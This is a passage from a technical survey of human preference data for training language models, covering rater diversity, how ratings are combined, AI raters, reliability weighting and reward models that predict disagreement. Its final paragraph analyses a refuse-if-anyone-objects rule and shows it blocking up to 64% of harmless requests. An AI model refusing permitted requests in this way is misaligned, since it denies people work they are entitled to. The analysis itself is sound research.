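Ali and colleagues tested whether differences between groups of raters carry over to trained models. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation, with the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 percentage points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White raters' ratings than with Black raters'.

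GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and two experts who assessed 50 of them agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average. Random scoring errors would mostly obscure differences between the models, but a consistent bias could create them. Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers than White raters did, and they may recognise forms of it that GPT-4o-mini misses. If so, a model trained on their ratings could score lower with GPT-4o-mini and higher with Black users. The experiment therefore can't show which group's ratings produce a better model, because that would require people from each group to judge the finished models.

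It also lacks a baseline for chance. Any two samples of raters produce somewhat different training data, and all seven language models learned from the same samples. Similar results across the models therefore don't rule out that a difference between, say, men and women came from which individuals happened to be sampled. Dividing the raters at random into equal groups and training on each would show how large such chance differences are.

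The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings made a larger difference than whose ratings they used:

| Training labels | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to the nearest grade | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging worked almost as well as preserving disagreement, although it also hides minority opinions. Majority voting's weak result therefore probably has more to do with the five-point scale than with hidden minority opinions. Three people who choose among five grades at random will all choose different ones 48% of the time, and the researchers broke ties at random. Many of the majority labels were therefore probably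 one person's rating, which would explain why majority voting did little better than a single rater. Three raters choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so the 53% may not carry over to ordinary comparisons.

Keeping only the unanimous ratings left about 15% of the answers, or around 260. The shortage of data could explain that poor result even if leaving out minority opinions had no effect.

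The same table offers some of the most direct evidence that extra raters can improve a finished policy. On the same set of answers, with one label per answer, averaging about three people's ratings reduced toxicity 57% more than using one person's rating. Averaging took about three times as many ratings, and Ali and colleagues did not test what the same number of ratings would have achieved if each had gone to a different answer. GPT-4o-mini's scores also don't measure whether the policy represents the raters' differing views any better.

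### Different raters need different answers

Recruiting people with different preferences achieves little if the answers they see are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that refers to their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, neither group can show which kind it prefers.

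Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers selected to reflect different values, such as tradition against secular reasoning, or security against self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis left out cases where people chose a standard Llama answer also on offer, so it may overstate how much people's everyday choices differ.

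Drawing several answers from the same model, as developers usually do, didn't solve the problem. On average, a set of four answers to a prompt included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one that favoured security 30% of the time. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

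They then tested whether a model could learn a particular value from each kind of answer. A GPT-4o judge acted as the rater, always choosing the answer closer to the target value, much as a pool of like-minded people would. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. Using PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, didn't help. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers did better than the original model about 70% to 90% of the time.

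The same judge also scored the results. Its labels matched hand-made ones on 86% of comparisons about tradition and 78% of those about self-expression. Using the same judge is reasonable for testing whether a value can be learned from the data, but it doesn't show that people who hold the value would like the trained model. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer should vary the answers before paying to diversify the raters. Raters will probably disagree more about varied answers, so a filter that keeps only comparisons with high agreement could remove the differences the developer wanted.

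Community Alignment, the dataset that grew out of this work, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare groups on the same prompt, which they can't do with PRISM.

### One expert or several non-experts

When a question has a right answer, whether to hire an expert depends on how accurate the other raters are and whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time. The table shows how many raters of lower accuracy are needed to match her, first when they decide one comparison by majority vote, and then when their verdicts are used as training data and each is on a different, close comparison. The last column uses the earlier result that a verdict with error rate η carries (1 − 2η)² as much information as a clean one.

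| Accuracy of the other raters | Raters whose majority is about 90% accurate | Separate verdicts worth one of the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 40 | 16 |
| 70% | 9 | 4 |
| 80% | 3 | 1.8 |

Raters for Community Alignment earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. If an expert costs three times as much as a non-expert, non-experts are better value for training data when they are right more than about 73% of the time.

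This changes if non-experts tend to make the same mistakes. If most of them get the same tenth of comparisons wrong, as in the earlier example of convincing falsehoods, an expert who is right 92% of the time is better than a panel of any size. This may well happen with medical or legal questions that have a plausible wrong answer. But part of an expert's advantage is access to facts, and giving ordinary raters a search engine and other tools, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues did, may be cheaper than hiring specialists.

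Experts still disagree on questions of taste. MT-Bench is a test in which people say which of two conversations with AI models is better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculate that MT-Bench's expert raters agreed on 66% of verdicts when choosing among three options. That is well within the usual range for raters without special training. A specialist may also prefer more technical detail than a beginner can follow, and the beginner is the better judge of how much is suitable.

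MultiPref would allow a more direct comparison, because equal numbers of crowdworkers and people with graduate degrees rate each pair of answers. If raters agreed more often with their own kind than with the other, the two kinds would differ in their standards or in the errors they share, and one rater of each kind would be more informative than two of the same kind. If they agreed equally often with both kinds, a rater with a graduate degree would add little beyond another opinion. Checking the factual answers separately would show whether the graduates judged those more accurately.

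### Whether an AI model can replace a rater

The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues designed, checks whether an AI model does about as well as a human rater. At least three people and the model label the same items. The researchers then leave out one person and ask whose labels match the remaining people's better, hers or the model's. If both match equally well on an item, both get credit for it. Let ρ_AI be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_human the share on which she does at least as well as the model. The model wins against her if there is statistically significant evidence that

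$$\rho_{\text{AI}} > \rho_{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

They repeat this for each person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is, at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. If an expert did at least as well as the model on 90% of items, and the model did at least as well as the expert on 75%, the 15-point gap would fall within the 0.2 allowance. With enough items, the model could then win despite being noticeably worse.

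Six models from 2024 or earlier took the test on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight of them with a plain prompt, and on a ninth when the prompt included four labelled examples. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset that compared answers from AI models, but each expert there had judged only 82 items on average. If a model and an expert earned different credit on 40% of those items, the standard error of the gap between them would be seven points. The model could then trail the expert by at most about eight points and still win, before the correction for multiple tests. The failure may therefore reflect a lack of data as well as a weakness of the models.

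*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that works when different people judge different items, as is usual in preference data. The test repeatedly draws a few human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%. If a panel's alpha is 0.44, its disagreement is 0.56, so the model passes if alpha falls no lower than about 0.38.

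They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 35%. That rose to 47% when they took the best of several prompts for each combination, although trying several prompts on the same data gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test, so a developer can run it on each new kind of comparison.

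A model that passes either test is a reasonable substitute for one rater, but it might not add anything new to a panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model under their test always predicts the majority vote. A model therefore scores better if it shares the raters' false beliefs than if it corrects them. To find out whether an AI rater makes different mistakes from human raters, a developer needs items with verified answers. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and suggest running the test separately for each group.

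Adding more AI raters often brings little variety. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine AI raters were worth only about two independent ones. Calderon and colleagues combined several models and prompts by majority vote, and the result was generally no better than one model with a few labelled examples. On MT-Bench, the combination of all models matched or beat a random expert on 74% of items, compared with 78% for GPT-4o alone. The 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested came from several developers but still favoured the same values. If models judge answers by the values they express in their own answers, a panel of all 21 would fail to represent most of the people whom a single model fails to represent. Asking one model to judge from several points of view might add more variety, as it did when models wrote answers, but the judgments would need checking against those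 of people who hold those views.

### Sending each comparison to a suitable rater

A developer can combine AI and human raters by giving each comparison to whichever is more likely to judge it correctly. Suppose an AI rater is right 90% of the time on four comparisons out of five and half the time on the rest, while a person is right 80% of the time on all of them. The AI would then rate the first group and the person would rate the rest.

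| Who judges what | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|
| A person judges everything | 80% |
| The AI rater judges everything | 82% |
| A person judges a random fifth, the AI rater the rest | 82% |
| A person judges the difficult fifth, the AI rater the rest | 88% |
| Three people vote on the difficult fifth, the AI rater judges the rest | 90% |

The gain comes entirely from knowing which comparisons are hard for the AI rater. With that knowledge, the developer needs human verdicts on only a fifth of the data and can afford repeated labels where they help most.

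Choosing those comparisons one by one is hard, since the small language models that Dsouza and Kovatchev tested couldn't predict where people would disagree. Dividing the work by type of question may be more reliable. Calderon and colleagues tested whether models could replace human raters. All the models they tried could do so in judging the colours of skin lesions, but they struggled with the shapes. For summaries, most models could replace raters in judging coherence and relevance, but not fluency or consistency with the source. A developer could run the same test on a sample of each type of question, then have people rate the types on which the AI rater fails.

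Besides improving accuracy, human raters can represent the people affected by a question. If that is their role, comparisons on questions that divide a population, such as the Malaysian one about privileges, should go to a balanced group of those people. An AI rater might predict the majority view very well and still have no standing to decide.

### Users as raters

Unlike hired raters, users know what they meant by an underspecified prompt. A chatbot can also collect their choices almost for free by occasionally showing two answers and asking which is better. But nobody pays users to read both answers carefully, and the developer can't easily ask them to judge the same pair again.

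Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose estimating how carefully each user chooses by taking the two answers from models of unequal strength. Let μ be how often careful users prefer the stronger model's answer, and η the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The chance that the user chooses the stronger model is then

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac12\big)$$

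If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. Suppose half of users are attentive and half click at random. A user who chooses the stronger model in 14 of 20 comparisons then has an 84% chance of being attentive, and one who chooses it in 10 of 20 has a 15% chance. Sorting users this way would misclassify almost one in five after 20 comparisons, but only about one in fifty after 100. Cai and Li alternate between estimating the mix of users and each user's attentiveness until both estimates settle, then train only on the choices of users they estimate to be attentive. They report that this filtering improved the trained models.

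Choices alone can't separate a user's attentiveness from the strength of the models. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or mostly clicking at random if μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that engineers or language experts estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. With 50 comparisons and a true μ of 0.7, the standard error is 6.5 points, about a third of the 20-point difference between a careful user and a random clicker. A user who asks only simple questions that both models answer equally well would look inattentive however carefully she read. Cai and Li suggest addressing this by grouping users or taking their prompts into account.

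Minority tastes are harder to handle because the method can mistake them for random clicking. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a careful user who prefers short ones may choose that model only half the time, and the method would discard her choices. The remaining users would then agree more but represent fewer people. Before removing a user, a developer could split her choices in half and check whether the same taste appears in both halves, as suggested for MultiPref's raters.

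## Models that keep each rater's judgement

A developer can train a model to predict how people will disagree about a comparison, instead of merging their verdicts. Such a model could use the minority votes that a majority label discards and show when no single answer will suit everyone. Researchers have tried estimating how reliable each rater is, predicting the spread of opinion about an answer, and predicting each person's verdicts. The best of these models detect comparisons that divide raters better than ordinary reward models do, but still not very well.

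### How ordinary reward models score a split

Zhang and colleagues checked whether reward models give the two answers more similar scores when raters disagree. They trained one model to predict helpfulness on HelpSteer2, with a single combined score per answer as its training target. The table gives the average gap between that model's scores for the two answers.

| Raters' verdicts | Average gap |
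|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.86 |
| Raters disagreed | 1.22 |
| Raters clearly favoured opposite answers | 1.34 |

The gap in scores for the strongest disagreements was 85% of the gap for comparisons where raters agreed. A policy trained on these scores would learn to take one side of a dispute almost as firmly as it learns to give an answer that everyone prefers.

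Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap could at least warn that raters were split. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen comparison on which raters split gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen one on which they agreed. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so split comparisons tended to have slightly larger gaps than agreed ones. These scores are probably no different from guessing, since the standard error is about 0.04 if 11% of the 500 MultiPref test comparisons were strong splits, as in the whole dataset. A public reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.40, which is harder to attribute to chance.

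### Weighting raters by reliability

The oldest way of using individual verdicts treats disagreement as error and tries to work out who is wrong. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together. A simplified version gives each rater one reliability, η, the chance that her verdict is right:

1. Take the majority label as the right answer, and set each rater's reliability to the share of her verdicts that match it.
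2. Use the reliabilities to calculate the probability that each answer is right.
3. Set each rater's reliability to the average probability that her verdicts are right, and repeat from step 2 until the figures settle.

If rater 1 prefers A, raters 2 and 3 prefer B, and both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds that A is right are

$$\frac{\eta_1}{1-\eta_1} \times \frac{1-\eta_2}{\eta_2} \times \frac{1-\eta_3}{\eta_3}$$

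Suppose three raters judge 100 comparisons. They all agree on 39, and the other two outvote rater 1 on 15, rater 2 on 19 and rater 3 on 27.

| Stage | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Chance that rater 1 is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, from majority labels | 85% | 81% | 73% | 33% |
| After one round | 83% | 77% | 66% | 42% |
| When the figures settle | 90% | 70% | 60% | 72% |

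By the end, rater 1's vote outweighs the other two combined, although nobody supplied correct answers. Her vote gets this weight because she agrees with rater 2 on 66% of comparisons and with rater 3 on 58%, while raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on only 54%.

This reasoning assumes that each comparison has one right answer and that raters make errors independently. If raters 2 and 3 both liked long answers, they would agree with each other more often, and the algorithm would rate them as reliable and rater 1 as unreliable. When raters disagree because their tastes differ, the algorithm treats the minority's preference as an error.

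Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapted the idea to data with only one verdict per comparison by using the language model's own prediction in place of the other raters. If the model gives the rater's chosen answer a probability p of being better, the probability that her verdict is right is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.8 picks an answer that the model gives only a 10% chance. Then w is 0.31, and training pulls the model mostly towards the answer she rejected. Her reliability also falls, because it is the average of w over her verdicts. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method could rely on the wrong labels if the starting model is badly misaligned.

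Cao and colleagues estimated a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 raters while training policies by direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with reference answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama 3 model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. Knowing who cast each vote may have contributed little to these gains. On other data with no rater identities, they treated all verdicts as coming from one person, and the win rate still rose by 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. The Mistral gain was that large when the reliability estimate, η, started at 0.9, but only 2.4 to 2.9 points with the three other starting values they tried.

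Liu and colleagues describe a related approach that puts a rater's reliability inside the Bradley-Terry model. For rater j,

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

When A scores 1.2 higher than the other answer, a rater with β = 1 chooses A 77% of the time, compared with 92% for β = 2 and 57% for β = 0.25. Careful and careless raters therefore differ most when the gap in quality is moderate, whereas a fixed η makes every comparison equally error-prone. But everyone with a positive β still favours the same answer, and a negative β reverses all of a person's preferences, so the model can't represent someone who likes short answers but agrees with other people about facts. Some versions let β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background, since a person can be reliable on code but unreliable on medicine.

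### A spread of rewards for each answer

A distributional reward model predicts the mean μ and variance σ² of the rewards that different people would give each answer. This lets it distinguish a comparison that nobody cares about from one that people care about in opposite ways. A single score per answer can't distinguish them, because the predicted probability that either answer is preferred is 50% in both cases.

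In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the difference between a rater's rewards for A and B follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ accounts for raters' tendency to like or dislike two similar answers together, and Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the share of ties. A difference in score between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and a larger one as a clear preference for A, with the same cut-offs for B. The model can therefore predict what share of raters will give each verdict, and training brings the predicted shares closer to the actual ones.

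The table shows the prediction for two pairs of answers with equal means. For simplicity, ρ is zero.

| Standard deviation of each answer's reward | Clearly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Clearly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 76% | 12% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 17% | 19% | 17% | 24% |

To detect when raters are split between answers A and B, Zhang and colleagues calculate |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate data. The result is low when the two mean scores are close relative to the spread of opinion. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict the share of raters who would give an answer each of the five helpfulness scores. To flag answers that divide raters, they multiply the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest scores. The product is large only if many raters are expected to give the lowest score and many others the highest.

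| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, from wins and losses | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, from graded verdicts | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of the five scores | – | 0.648 |

Predicting the spread barely affected accuracy. The model trained on graded verdicts matched individual MultiPref raters 66.4% of the time, almost the same rate as the best Bradley-Terry model.

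An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. Suppose 1,000 comparisons include 110 strong splits, and a developer sets aside the 100 with the highest warning scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width for split and agreed comparisons, about 20 of those 100 will be strong splits, compared with 11 in a random selection. That is too few to treat every flagged comparison as a split. The scores could still help a developer decide where to buy extra verdicts, since a flagged comparison is almost twice as likely as a random one to be a strong split.

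Graded verdicts probably help because wins and losses carry so little information about the variance. Wins and losses also leave out ties, which make up about 26% of MultiPref's verdicts according to *ResponseRank*. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 remove this ambiguity by fixing the scale.

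Fang and colleagues fix it by asking whether each answer is above a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which amounts to grading it bad, acceptable or good. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores for the shares of people who place it above each threshold, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, and half of all people call each of two answers good. Both answers then have a mean of 1. If 90% of people call the first answer at least acceptable and 69% call the second at least acceptable, the standard deviation is 0.8 for the first and 2 for the second.

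The experiments used grades from another reward model or an AI judge. With grades from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the vote shares. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it scored slightly lower than the Bradley-Terry model, 58.2% to 59.3%. Much of the RewardBench gain may come from the AI judge's knowledge. A single judge's grade also contains no information about how people differ, so the method still needs to be tested with grades from several people, and on how well it detects disagreement between raters.

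A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't represent two opposed groups of raters with nobody in between. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict distributions with several peaks. On HelpSteer2's individual ratings, it predicted them more often for answers that raters disagreed on more. But with only three to five raters per answer, scores of 2, 2 and 5 could come from two opposed groups or from one rater's misclick.

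### Predicting each person's verdicts

If the data record who cast each vote, a model can learn each rater's habits. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) did this for hate speech, using 27,665 social media posts, each judged by about three of 18 raters. Their model uses shared layers to turn a post into a list of numbers, then a separate output layer for each rater to predict that rater's vote. It therefore predicts 18 votes on every post, including those of the 15 or so raters who never saw it.

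They compared the majority of these predicted votes with the majority of the real ones, using F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flagged. The model with 18 outputs scored 59.5 out of 100, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. A likely reason is that majority labels can contradict one another when different people judge similar posts. The 18-output model took 22 minutes to train, and the majority-label model took 21. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes, and they scored only 53.5 because some raters had labelled too few posts.

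The variance of the predicted votes also matched real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47, so a developer who only wants to find divisive items may not need to model individual raters.

Separate output layers need many labels from each person. The hate speech raters supplied about 4,800 each. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, where 29 of 82 raters had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, the same method beat majority labels on only two of six emotions. MultiPref has about 184 verdicts per rater. These are more evenly balanced than labels for rare emotions, so each one gives more information about the rater, but an output layer on a 7-billion-parameter language model can have 4,096 weights to fit from those 184 verdicts.

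Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, reduced this problem by giving all raters the same output layer. Each rater gets an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns and adds to the numbers representing the text. Training keeps the embeddings small, so a rater with few labels stays close to the average rater. It also moves the embeddings of raters who label the same texts alike closer together. The table gives F1 averaged over raters, so each rater counts equally regardless of how many labels they gave.

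| Task | Majority labels | Separate outputs | Rater embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

Models with a separate output for each rater did worse than a model that ignored the differences between raters. Models with rater embeddings did slightly better than that model, though the gain on irony was about as large as the variation between runs.

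This design would not carry over directly to preferences. If the output layer is linear with weights w, adding a rater's embedding f to a text's representation e gives w·e + w·f. The second term is the same for every text, so it can make a rater stricter or more lenient, but it cancels out when the model subtracts one answer's score from the other's. The rater's numbers have to multiply the answer's features instead. Liu and colleagues describe a personalised reward of this kind:

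$$r_v(x,y) = v^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y)$$

Here φ holds the features of an answer, v describes the rater, and the matrix Θ links the two through a small number of shared dimensions of taste. Suppose answer A is one unit briefer than B and one unit less detailed. A rater who weights brevity at 1 and detail at 0.2 chooses A 69% of the time, and a rater with the weights reversed chooses it 31% of the time. The two raters can still agree about which of two other answers is more accurate.

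Such flexibility may matter more as the number of raters grows. *PrefMoE* (2026) kept the number of comparisons fixed and increased the number of raters from 10 to 100 on simulated control tasks. Ordinary reward models got worse, including one designed to filter out wrong labels. A reward model made of several specialised parts, with a router that assigns each input to some of them, performed about as well with 100 raters as with 10. Adding raters with different preferences can therefore harm a model that can represent only one set of preferences. This may not hold for language models.

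### Simulating the missing raters

To fill in the opinions missing from datasets with one verdict per comparison, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B judge each comparison ten times. If k of the n simulated verdicts favour one answer, they calculate a margin

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

and change the Bradley-Terry loss to −log σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l) − m). The margin is 1 if all ten simulated verdicts agree, 0.8 if they split nine to one, and 0 if they split evenly. With a margin of 1, a score difference of 1.2 counts as only 0.2, so training pushes the scores further apart. An evenly split comparison gets the ordinary loss. The method thus widens the gap on agreed comparisons but does nothing directly to shrink it on split ones. Because the margin ignores which answer the simulated raters favoured, it is also 1 when all ten contradict the human rater,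 and training then reinforces the human's verdict.

For the test, three people guessed how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between these guesses and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44 pairs, it stayed at 0.80. Each correlation on the 106 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the improvement is uncertain even after accounting for both models having scored the same pairs.

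The experiment therefore used simulated disagreement for training and estimated disagreement for testing. Asking a language model ten times may not produce the same variation as asking ten people, and the small models that Dsouza and Kovatchev tested disagreed on almost entirely different items from the human raters. Padmakumar and colleagues themselves describe several people's verdicts as the gold standard for the margin. MultiPref could supply those verdicts. Leaving ties aside, the margin would be 1 for a vote of four to none, 0.5 for three to one and 0 for two to two.

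Later work on real raters' votes has mostly tested distributional models and reliability weights. Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on detecting disagreement, because they compared the disagreements their models flagged with real disagreements among raters.

### What these models cost

A distributional model needs several verdicts on at least some comparisons. Once trained, it can scan comparisons that have only one verdict. Zhang and colleagues recommend this because it costs less than buying several verdicts for every comparison. A personalised model needs many verdicts from each person, though not on the same comparisons. With 184 verdicts, we can distinguish a rater who picks the shorter answer 60% of the time from one with no length preference, because the standard error is under four points. With only 20 verdicts, the standard error is 11 points, which is too large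 to tell them apart.

Collecting more information from each rater can reduce the number of raters needed. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked people to estimate the probability that an image showed a cat, a truck and so on, and to consider how 100 other workers might answer. Image classifiers trained on about six such responses per image performed about as well as classifiers trained on 51 ordinary labels, although each response took longer to collect. A developer could similarly ask raters what share of people would prefer answer A. This works only if raters know other people's preferences, and they are less likely to know how others judge style than how others would label a blurry photograph.

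A dataset may also lack the records these models need. A distributional model needs only vote counts, but per-rater models and reliability weights need an identifier that links each rater's judgements. Mokhberian and colleagues note that most public datasets used to leave out individual labels, though releasing them has become common.

A model can learn noise as if it were a difference of opinion, because a larger variance fits both. Noise also lowers test scores. If a third of the comparisons counted as split were ones where the raters really agreed but someone clicked carelessly, even a perfect detector of real splits would score only about 0.83. A developer who has no repeated comparisons to measure the noise can still test whether a per-rater model predicts new verdicts better with the right rater's identity than with a randomly chosen one. If it does, that is evidence of stable differences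 between raters, though these may include stable mistakes.

### What a policy can do with a split

A developer who knows that people want different answers could have the policy ask the user which kind she wants, offer more than one, adapt to information about her, or follow a stated rule. The votes help the developer choose among these options, but they aren't enough on their own.

Suppose 55% of users want a brief answer to a prompt and 45% want a detailed one. Asking users which they want spares the 45% the wrong kind of answer but adds a turn for everyone. If c is the harm to a user of getting the wrong kind of answer and q is the burden of the question, asking is better on average when q is less than 0.45c. With a 95–5 split, q must be less than 0.05c. Raters' choices show the split but not q or c, and c may be much larger for the minority, as it was for students who needed to hear about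 the Pell Grant.

Offering both answers makes the reply longer, and adapting to the user requires information she may not want to share. A developer who has to give everyone one answer could choose the one that the fewest people would strongly dislike. Fang and colleagues tried something similar by ranking answers on a low quantile of the predicted rewards. At the tenth percentile, an answer with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.16, and one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −1.56. Low quantiles selected better answers in their test, but another reward model scored the answers, so the result doesn't show that more users were satisfied.

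Liu and colleagues argue that a developer has to decide, before choosing a model, whether to estimate average, group, personal or robust preferences. The developer still has to make that decision when using a more detailed model. Chua and colleagues observe that training can still reduce several acceptable answers to one, even when it accounts for diverse preferences.

Automatic evaluation can also penalize models that ask for clarification. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons on which raters diverged, about as often as when raters agreed. On a set of underspecified prompts, a judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.9. A developer who trains a policy to ask questions may see the policy's benchmark score fall even if it serves users better. Zhang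 and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability.

Stated rules suit questions such as whether to refuse a request, where people may reasonably expect the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues mention one such rule, which is to refuse if anyone thinks that complying is unsafe. This rule becomes stricter as the developer asks more people. If each rater has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a harmless request, a panel of four would block 19% of such requests and a panel of twenty would block 64%. A rule based on the share of raters who object, such as one in ten, doesn't become stricter just because the panel grows, but the developer still has to explain why the threshold is one in ten rather than one in three.
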